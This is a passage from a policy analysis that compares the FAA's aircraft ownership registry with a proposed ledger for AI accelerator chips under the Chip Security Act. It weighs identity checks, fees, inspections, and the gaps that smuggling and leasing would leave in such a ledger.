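In 2024 Convergence Analysis evaluated a policy under which BIS would require manufacturers to register new high-end chips and owners to report transfers. It thought registration would be fairly easy, because BIS could work directly with two or three American vendors. Getting transfers abroad reported looked much harder. The United States already required American organisations to report transfers of certain goods, such as military technology, but had no precedent for requiring this of two foreign companies dealing with each other. It could threaten to cut non-compliant companies off from American supply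 chains, but this risked angering allies.

Convergence Analysis also judged that on-chip security features would be hard to implement and could probably be bypassed, so it did not expect the government to require them soon. Congress has since focused mostly on verifying chips' locations and has largely set registration aside. Huizenga's text partly avoids the difficulty by not requiring any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

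The design in which buyer and seller both confirm every sale would have an international non-profit run the ledger. The buyer must confirm because otherwise a seller could report chips as sold and keep them. If each chip contained a secret cryptographic key, the buyer could prove possession by having the chip sign a message. The design doesn't require this proof, because it would be impractical for a reseller with a warehouse full of sealed boxes to install every chip.

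The same design would also pay owners to register accurately. The manufacturer would pay a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would receive it in five annual instalments. On a $30,000 chip, that is $300 a year, which is too little to deter a smuggler, but a company that bought 10,000 chips would give up $3 million a year by not registering them. If nobody claimed an instalment, the registry would also learn that something might be wrong sooner than the FAA, which can take up to seven years to find out through renewal.

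### How the two goods compare

| | Aircraft | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 310,000 on the US registry in spring 2026 | Millions made each year worldwide |
| Price | About $350,000 to $900,000 for the ageing jets that traffickers bought | $10,000 to $40,000 in 2023; about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025 |
| Identifying mark | N-number on the outside | Serial number, usually out of sight inside a server |
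| Useful life | Often several decades | Perhaps five years for training advanced models |
| Makers | Many, including amateur builders | Nvidia and AMD had over 95 per cent of the market in 2024 |
| How they are sold | Usually one at a time | Singly, in servers or with a whole data centre |
| Who uses them | Owners, lessees and charter firms | Often remote customers who rent them |

Too many AI accelerators change hands for a chip registry to copy the FAA's procedures. An FAA examiner spends about half an hour on each document. If a million accelerators changed hands in a year and each needed one document, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 full-time examiners. A chip registry would have to accept long lists of serial numbers and process them by computer. That would be much cheaper, but nobody would review each sale, and one mistake in a file could affect thousands of chips.

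Reporting delays matter more for chips than for aircraft because chips have shorter useful lives. The five-year deposit reflects one designer's guess at how long a chip remains relevant to training advanced models. An aircraft registration lasts seven years. If chip registrations lasted as long, a chip could change hands without a report and become obsolete before its first renewal. A chip ledger could eventually drop old models, as the non-profit design suggests, whereas the FAA has to keep track of any aircraft that can still fly, however old.

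An aircraft is also sold as one object with one number, while a server holds several accelerators and has its own serial number. If a technician replaces a faulty chip, a registry of servers won't show the change, but a registry of chips will be wrong until somebody updates it.

The real owner of AI chips can change without any chips being sold. Suppose a company owns a data centre with 50,000 accelerators, and a foreign investor buys all the company's shares. The company still holds title to every chip, so a ledger that records only transfers of title would miss the change. Valiair took over the aircraft trustee SACI in the same way, but that purchase was public and the FAA was already involved. A private sale of a data-centre company could easily escape notice.

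Renting separates owners from users far more often for AI accelerators than for aircraft. A charter customer has to board the jet, but a cloud provider can rent out the same accelerator by the hour to customers who may be on another continent and never learn which building it is in. Some chip designers also keep their chips and sell only access to them, as Convergence Analysis noted. A record of sales would not show who trains models on those chips. A record of end-users would help only if "end-user" meant the customer rather than the cloud provider.

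Regulators would also have to decide which chips to register. Aircraft are easy to recognise, but some powerful graphics cards work equally well for video games and AI. Huizenga would leave out chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres. This would spare gamers the paperwork, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to market borderline chips for other uses.

### An unregistered chip still runs

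The largest difference is that an aircraft needs valid registration to fly lawfully and has to land where people can see it. A chip with electricity, cooling and usually a network connection works equally well whether or not anyone has recorded its owner, and it sits in a locked building where a passer-by cannot read its serial number.

The strongest reason aircraft owners have to register is that they cannot legally fly otherwise. Chip buyers would have no such reason to file with a registry that only recorded ownership. A buyer who filed nothing could start using the servers immediately and might never be asked about them.

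Chips are also less likely to be discovered by chance because they are kept inside buildings. The officials who inspected US-registered aircraft in Guatemala could walk up to each one and compare it with its papers. A chip inspector needs permission to enter the building, and a country that wants the chips may refuse. Visibility is still a limited safeguard, as the drug flights showed.

Discovering a violation late, however, is more useful for chips than for aircraft. Cancelling a registration achieved little once a cartel had made its single flight, but a smuggled accelerator is valuable because it can run for years. If the authorities learn after six months that somebody has diverted 5,000 chips, seizing or disabling them would still deprive the smuggler of most of their useful life.

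Disabling AI chips remotely would be the nearest equivalent to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted regulators to stop chips without the proper export licence from booting up. The bill Foster now plans would require a chip's licence to be checked before the chip could connect. The Chip Security Act is much more limited. Huizenga's text says that it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

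There are good reasons for that caution. Anyone who stole the means of disabling chips could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. Official mistakes would also do a lot of harm. The SACI grounding affected hundreds of owners, and a single data centre may have thousands of customers with no say in who owns its chips. Nvidia has said that it wants no kill switches or backdoors in its products, and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, agrees with Nvidia on this. Without the power to disable chips, the government might know exactly where a diverted chip is and still be unable to stop anyone using it.

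### Where chips would be easier to track

AI chips come from fewer makers than aircraft do, which would make a new chip ledger easier to start. The FAA's registry includes aircraft that people built in their garages, whereas fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could produce advanced AI chips in 2023, according to Asterisk. Manufacturers also already mark the chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. If they reported every new chip, the ledger would include each one from the day it left the factory. It would miss chips sold before it began, but these would gradually become obsolete.

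Chips are also most dangerous in large numbers, which are hard to hide. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of accelerators, in data centres that Asterisk compared to football fields. Losing track of one chip therefore matters less than losing track of one aircraft, which can carry two tons of cocaine. A ledger could still be useful with a fair number of small errors, as long as they didn't add up to a hidden cluster.

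Spreading the work across many sites could weaken this advantage. In 2023 Asterisk estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on laptops would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops would have cost $24 million, compared with perhaps $4 million to $12 million for the original training, and the article called the set-up infeasible at the time. Today's leading models need far more computation than GPT-3 did. Someone avoiding registered chips in this way would still need much more money and time, though better methods of distributed training could reduce both.

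Chips can also report their location through the software that operates them. The CAIS Action Fund says that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and that a software update is enough to add this function. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it doesn't show who owns the chip or which of two data centres in the same city has it.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Since December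 2025 it has offered customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

These examples suggest that a chip can be located when its owner cooperates. An owner who is hiding chips could block the signals, refuse the update or try to fake the reply. Refusing would at least leave a gap that somebody could notice, unlike an unreported aircraft sale. Owners who need the manufacturer's repairs and new software would also find it hard to break off contact for long. How much a smuggler would lose without that support matters a great deal for any ledger, and probably varies with the chip and the skill of the people running it.

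### What the smuggling charges suggest about intermediaries

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This appears to be the case against the Super Micro co-founder, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 accelerators at roughly $31,000 each, or fewer if that total included the rest of the servers.

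The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes allegations that the smugglers used dummy servers and moved labels using hair dryers. If those allegations are true, an inspector who counted the machines and checked their labels against a list might have found nothing wrong. Moving a sticker is easier than repainting an aircraft's tail number or forging its bill of sale. The number inside the chip is harder to move, but an inspector has to switch the server on or open it to read it.

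The allegations resemble the Aircraft Guaranty case in that the record depended on an intermediary whom the authorities had reason to trust. But Debra Mercer-Erwin ran a trust company, while the Super Micro defendant co-founded a company that builds the servers. If insiders at such companies can divert chips, having only a few firms to regulate is a less reliable advantage than it seems, because the ledger would start from information that those insiders might be able to falsify.

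A drug trafficker's shell company has to look American, while a chip smuggler's has to look like a genuine customer in a country where the United States allows sales. Both hide the real user behind a name that meets the rules, much like the nominees whom the FAA forbids. Supporters of the Chip Security Act mention Malaysia and Indonesia as places where buyers might pass chips on to China. Carlos Villarrutia's aircraft companies needed little more than an address and a bank account, but a chip smuggler's company would also need somewhere to put the servers, or at least convincing dummies, if Commerce insisted on audits.

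The Washington Examiner mentions a second case, involving 600 chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, roughly nine times the price of an H100, so the 600 are probably servers with several chips inside. Neither case is evidence of how common smuggling is, since both involve people whom investigators caught. The cases suggest that the most useful witness may be an employee who saw the dummy servers arrive, and the Senate's whistleblower bill would give that person a reason to call BIS.

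## Lessons for the design of an AI accelerator ownership ledger

An ownership ledger that applied the FAA's rules to AI accelerators would be the simplest to build, but it would miss a lot, as a hypothetical series of deals illustrates.

Suppose that Prairie Cloud, a Texas company, sells 250 servers containing 2,000 accelerators to Delmar, a Florida broker that holds the equivalent of an aircraft dealer's certificate. At $31,000 each, the accelerators are worth about $62 million. Delmar sells them to Juniper Compute, a Delaware LLC wholly owned by a US trustee on behalf of a foreign investor. Juniper registers the chips because its bank insists. It leases them to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, which later sends 400 of them to another country and scraps 100 more.

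| Step | What the copied ledger contains | What it misses | What would repair the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie owns the chips | Prairie's name and address | Which building the chips are in | A field for custody |
| Prairie sells to Delmar, and neither reports it | Still Prairie | The sale | A benefit that depends on filing; a reporting duty for brokers; regular confirmation |
| Delmar sells to Juniper | Juniper, at its registered agent's address, with the trustee's name in an attached document | The investor, and whether the person who signed for Juniper is genuine | Identity checks; a field for control; linked names |
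| Juniper leases the chips to the operator | Still Juniper | The operator, and the move to Malaysia | Fields for control and custody; an export record |
| The operator moves 400 chips | Juniper, for all 2,000 | The move | A surprise inspection, if it comes in time |
| The operator scraps 100 chips | Juniper, for all 2,000 | The scrapping | A scrapping record backed by evidence |

Fees close none of these gaps themselves, but somebody has to pay for the checks that do.

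### Check identity when an entry is made

The FAA once registered an aircraft to a company whose supposed members were an identity theft victim and "John Doe". The case is strong evidence that false names get through when nobody checks them, but it doesn't show how often people submit them. In the chip ledger, a stranger could sign for Juniper using the name of someone falsely listed as a director.

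An identity check would probably stop that stranger, but it would be less effective against a front company. In 2014 the FAA registered an aircraft to a US corporation that claimed to own it. According to court documents that GAO reviewed, the corporation was acting for entities with ties to the Sinaloa cartel. Checking that the corporation existed would have made no difference. The police had learned of the purchase by other means, and they seized the aircraft shortly after the buyers made the final payment.

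The ledger therefore also needs to record whom Juniper is acting for. Its designer can borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Since March 2022, FATF has required countries to ensure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners, according to its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023). *Verification of Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024), a note from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, defines "adequate" as sufficient to identify the people behind a company and how they exercise ownership or control.

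The standard now requires verification of the answers but gives little detail on what counts as enough, according to Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*. A chip ledger would need its own test. Its operator could ask for an identity document from each person who controls the buyer, confirm with the state that the company exists, and contact the seller using details already on file. Contacting the seller would probably have exposed the aircraft broker who forged 22 owners' signatures.

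The best objection to collecting buyers' personal details is the one the FAA made in 2005, that it burdens honest owners. This objection is weak for a company spending $62 million, which its bank will have investigated anyway, but stronger for a university laboratory buying one server. The ledger's operator could check each buyer only once, when the buyer opens an account, and exempt very small purchases. But a large buyer might then split its orders among many small companies to avoid the check.

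### Record title, control and custody separately

An FAA inspector could not find out who was flying a Boeing 737 in the United Arab Emirates, either from the registry or from the plane's foreign trustor. Another FAA inspector found problems with US-registered aircraft in Panama only because somebody told him where to look. He examined the aircraft in 2011 and 2013 at the Panamanian authorities' request. Of 16 aircraft, ten had maintenance problems and two were not airworthy, according to GAO.

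For Juniper's chips, a better ledger would have an entry like this:

- **Title:** Juniper Compute.
- **Control:** the foreign investor, who controls Juniper through the trustee, and the Malaysian operator, which decides what the chips are used for.
- **Custody:** the address of the data centre, and the company that runs the building.

The aircraft evidence strongly supports collecting this information, since inspectors needed it and could not get it from the registry. The FAA has never tried the extra fields, so the same evidence can't show whether they would stay accurate.

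The main objection rests on that uncertainty. A cloud provider's customers may change every hour, far more often than a charter jet's operators. A field that is usually out of date could be worse than none, because an investigator might trust it. The FAA avoids the problem by asking owners for operators' names only when it needs them.

This works only if the owner knows the answer, and DOT auditors found that trustees often could not say who or where the beneficial owner was. Letting companies hold ownership information and produce it on request also failed, according to Tax Justice Network's *No, the proposals are not enough* (2022), which argues that FATF tightened its company rules for that reason and criticises it for then proposing the same approach for trusts. FATF has since revised its standard on trusts, and its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements*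 (2024) covers how to verify the information.

A sensible ledger would record only the facts that change slowly, namely the investor, the building and any lease longer than, say, 90 days. The operator would keep its own log of hourly customers and produce it on request. An operator could still falsify the log to hide a customer, so inspectors would need a way to check it, perhaps against payment records.

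### Store names as searchable data under a common identifier

Treasury officials search the FAA's public registry for aircraft that belong to people under US sanctions. They told GAO that this can work when they know that a sanctioned person controls a company and the company has registered the aircraft directly. The search is harder when the registered owner is a shell company or uses a voting trust. For years the FAA had some of the names the officials needed, but only in scanned images.

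This is good evidence for searchable names because it comes from people who struggled to use the record. The evidence for a common identifier is weaker. GAO recommended one and the FAA has built it, but nobody has yet published results showing that it helped find an owner.

The identifier would probably matter more for chips than for aircraft, because chips are most dangerous in large numbers. Suppose the investor behind Juniper controls three other companies through different trustees, and each has bought 1,500 accelerators. A common identifier would let a regulator see that one person controls 6,500 chips, which the ledger would otherwise list under four apparently unrelated buyers, the largest with 2,000. It would also make splitting orders less useful.

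The identifier works only if each person receives just one. GAO wanted the FAA to collect each individual's date of birth, physical address and driver's or pilot's licence number, and each company's address, home state and taxpayer number. Foreign investors won't have most of the American numbers, so a chip ledger would also need passport details or foreign company numbers. Clerks would have to enter all this consistently. The FAA has software that checks the format of addresses, but its staff can override the prompts.

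A searchable list of who has AI chips, and where, would be valuable to thieves, foreign spies and competitors. This objection is serious, and it is stronger for chips than for aircraft because anyone can already watch aircraft take off. Restricting access would reduce the danger, but it would also prevent journalists from spotting anomalies like the thousand aircraft registered in a town with no airport. The ledger could publish each owner's approximate number of chips and keep the addresses confidential, though rivals could still infer something about a company's plans.

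### Make something the owner needs depend on a valid entry

Aircraft owners act quickly when their registration is at stake. Some had returned their old certificates and filed new papers within ten days of the SACI grounding. The law firm handling the applications told Lynch that it could re-register an aircraft within days of receiving the old certificate. An invalid certificate could also affect the insurance owners must carry, according to the UK regulator's alert *Grounding of United States of America (N) Registered Aircraft held in trust* (CAA, 2026).

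The finding strongly supports this lesson for owners who want to keep using what they own. It doesn't apply to traffickers who bought a jet for one flight, but chip smugglers need their chips to keep running.

But an unregistered chip still runs, so the law would have to create the need. Several benefits could depend on a valid entry:

- **Legal priority.** A buyer who registered first would have a better claim than a later buyer of the same chips, as with aircraft. This would protect Juniper if Delmar sold the chips twice. It would mean little to a smuggler who pays cash, and US lenders can already file claims on business equipment with state governments.
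- **Warranty and repairs.** The manufacturer would serve only the registered owner. This would be a stronger incentive for Juniper, which needs replacements when chips fail. A smuggler might strip some chips for parts.
- **A refundable deposit.** Under the deposit scheme described earlier, at 5 per cent of the price, registering Juniper's chips would be worth up to $3.1 million.

Withholding security updates as well would be a mistake, because a clerk who mistyped a serial number could leave a hospital's servers open to attack. Withholding the other benefits carries a milder form of the same risk, since a wrong entry can hurt an honest owner. Money is the safest penalty because the government can correct an error by paying a deposit late with interest, whereas it can't undo a week of downtime at a data centre.

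### Hold trustees and brokers to account without stranding their clients

Aircraft Guaranty's owner went to prison for helping traffickers, which supports strict supervision of intermediaries. The SACI case supports protecting the people who rely on intermediaries, because SACI's clients lost the use of their aircraft through a defect in the trustee.

The FAA had few options between doing nothing and grounding everybody. It could not even revoke the dealer's certificate of the broker who had committed forgery. FAA agents told GAO they had also found dealers acting as nominees for foreign entities by registering aircraft under their own certificates. The registry could have warned suspicious intermediaries that it would refuse to serve them in the future, but it generally didn't.

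Disclosure to clients did not prevent the SACI problem either. According to NBAA (2026), a 2013 policy requires trustees to state where they were formed, verify the citizenship of their executives and voters, and confirm that US citizens have actual control. Prospective clients are supposed to be able to see this information. SACI, which said it had relied on legal advice, still took on hundreds of aircraft. Clients are unlikely to apply the citizenship test correctly if a trustee's own lawyers can get it wrong.

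The regulator of a chip ledger could license trustees and brokers, re-examine them every year, and fine or suspend them individually. Under such a licence, Delmar would have to report buying the 2,000 chips even if it planned to resell them the next day. If the regulator suspended Juniper's trustee, an approved substitute would take over for, say, 60 days. The chips could keep running during that time, but nobody could sell or move them.

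The weak point of this design is the grace period, which would give a guilty client 60 days to empty the building. A few lorries can carry 250 servers. The regulator would have to inspect the chips on the day of the suspension and again at the end of the grace period, which may be difficult in Malaysia. The SACI case is good evidence of the harm an abrupt grounding causes, but we can't tell from it whether a grace period is worth the risk, because the FAA didn't try a gentler alternative.

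### Require periodic confirmation, and record exports and scrapping

This lesson has the best evidence because the FAA changed its rules and recorded what happened. After decades of reminders, about a third of the records were still wrong. The FAA then made registrations expire, which removed tens of thousands of obsolete records. A seven-year term would be far too long for chips. At the rate of unreported sales assumed in the earlier stale-share model, annual confirmation would leave about 3 per cent of entries wrong on average, compared with 18 per cent for a seven-year term.

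A dishonest owner could still confirm a false entry every year, so the ledger would also need inspections. Rehman points out that nuclear inspections happen at random or at short notice, and chip inspections should too.

Inspectors could test a random sample of Juniper's 2,000 chips. Suppose they choose 20 and ask the operator to produce them. If 400 chips are missing, there is a 99 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and inspectors would have to test about 280 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. A small sample would therefore probably detect the loss of a large cluster but could easily miss the loss of a few chips. The calculation assumes that inspectors can identify each chip by reading the number inside it, since smugglers can move the labels.

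Scrapping needs its own record because old numbers are useful to criminals. GAO describes "cloned" aircraft, which are painted with the N-number of another, validly registered aircraft. The Malaysian operator could similarly put the numbers of scrapped chips on dummies to fool an inspector, or report that 100 smuggled chips were scrapped. The ledger could require a recycler's certificate and retire each number permanently. Recyclers can lie too, but inspectors could check a sample of the debris.

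The ledger should keep the entry for exported chips open until someone in the destination country confirms their arrival. Unlike exported aircraft, the chips would have no foreign registry to go to, so if Juniper's entry were closed at the border, the government would lose track of them when it most wants to follow them.

These requirements would take up honest owners' staff time, and some owners would miss deadlines. Congress extended aircraft registration to seven years because of the same complaint. The complaint is weaker for a company that can upload a list of serial numbers from its inventory system, but stronger for data centres kept offline for security, where staff would have to collect the information by hand.

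### Fund verification from fees

If the $5 aircraft registration fee had kept up with inflation, it would have been $41 in 2019. GAO estimated in 1993 that the FAA had forgone about $6.5 million since 1968 by charging less than its costs. The FAA has been working on raising the fee since 2013.

These figures are strong evidence that a fixed fee falls behind costs and is hard to raise later. They are weaker evidence that a higher fee would have produced better records, because FAA officials gave reasons besides money for not verifying applications. With more money, the agency might have processed the same forms faster but still not verified them.

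A chip ledger would face the same shortage of money from the start. Convergence Analysis describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency most likely to run it, as severely underfunded and possibly unable to enforce registration without more money. A fee of $10 per accelerator would raise $10 million on a million chips, more than four times the annual cost that the Congressional Budget Office estimated for the Chip Security Act. The fee would add about 0.03 per cent to the price of a $31,000 chip. Congress could tie the fee to the cost of the work, so that it rises with that cost without a new rule each time.

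A fee can also discourage people from filing. If Delmar has to pay $20,000 to report a purchase that nobody else will notice, it has one more reason not to report it. The manufacturer should therefore pay the whole fee when it first sells the chip, and every later filing should be free. Manufacturers would object that they were paying to supervise their customers' customers, and they would presumably pass the cost on to buyers.

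### What no repair would catch

Suppose everybody in the example lies. The investor pays a retired teacher with a genuine passport to pose as Juniper's beneficial owner. The trustee vouches for her, Delmar and Juniper confirm the sale, and the operator confirms the lease. She passes the identity check because she is a real person, and the common identifier correctly links all her files even though they are false. As with the corporation that fronted for the cartel's associates, evidence of the fraud would have to come from outside the ledger, perhaps from a bank that noticed who had supplied the $62 million.

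The 400 chips that the operator moves are another problem, because nobody sold them or exchanged any documents. The ledger will be wrong from the day they leave until an inspector visits. If the operator learns of the visit and brings the chips back in time, the ledger will never be corrected. Checking location by signal could shorten the delay, but only for chips that are connected and respond.

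The operator could leave all 2,000 chips in the approved building and rent them over the internet to a customer in a country barred from buying them. The ledger's entries for title, control and custody would all be correct, but they would not show who was training a model on the chips. The investor could also sign a private contract that gives somebody else the profits and the final say over Juniper. Unless one of the parties disclosed this, the entry for control would be out of date once the contract was signed.

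### The dispute over an imperfect ledger

Supporters of tracking argue that a flawed record still helps investigators. In a document from Senator Cotton's office, the Senate sponsors of the Chip Security Act concede that "no tool is foolproof" but want location checks anyway because smugglers have been so inventive. Convergence Analysis predicted that a registry enforced worldwide would quickly reduce smuggling. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that six companies had told congressional leaders that stronger verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

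Several aircraft cases suggest that even a poor ledger would give investigators someone to question if Juniper's chips turned up in the wrong country. While researching an attorney who had set up companies for sanctioned people, GAO found another aircraft he had been involved with. GAO saw signs of trade-based money laundering in the aircraft's papers and referred it to Homeland Security Investigations. One FAA agent checked each day's new registrations against other sources and passed leads to the police. Aircraft Guaranty's filings were often false, but they named a company whose owner prosecutors could put on trial.

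Opponents argue that a flawed record misleads those who rely on it and burdens those who comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejects "blanket mandates" for unproven on-chip mechanisms as likely to be complex and costly and to damage global trust in American chips. Much of this doesn't apply to a ledger, because it needs no new hardware. The objection about cost still applies, and the one about trust would too if foreign customers disliked having their names in an American ledger.

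The evidence that the aircraft registry gave false assurance is at least as good as the evidence that it produced useful leads. Traffickers valued an N-number partly because it made foreign officials less suspicious, which made the registry worse than uninformative. Of six aircraft that GAO linked to sanctioned owners, five had received expedited registration. The registry also burdened honest owners. SACI's clients lost the use of their aircraft over a trustee's citizenship, while traffickers treated losing a jet as a business expense.

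Both sides rely on individual cases, and nobody has counted how many investigations the registry helped or how many inspections it discouraged. But they partly describe different uses of the same record. The investigators who got leads treated an entry as a claim to test, while the officials who were falsely reassured treated an N-number as a sign of American approval.

A chip ledger could encourage users to be more sceptical of its records by issuing no certificate. Anyone entitled to search it would see each statement with its source and the date and method of the last check. Juniper's entry might show that the bank had confirmed the company's title in March, that the trustee had supplied the investor's name, which nobody had verified, and that an inspector had last seen the chips 14 months ago. A customs officer who read that would have little reason to clear a shipment. Some officials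 would ignore the dates, and honest owners would still have to file.

The ledger's operator could also measure its error rate, which the FAA has not done for the names of registered owners. Each year, inspectors could choose a few hundred entries at random, trace the chips and publish the share of entries that were wrong. If that share stayed high after several years, Congress would have good reason to close the ledger.
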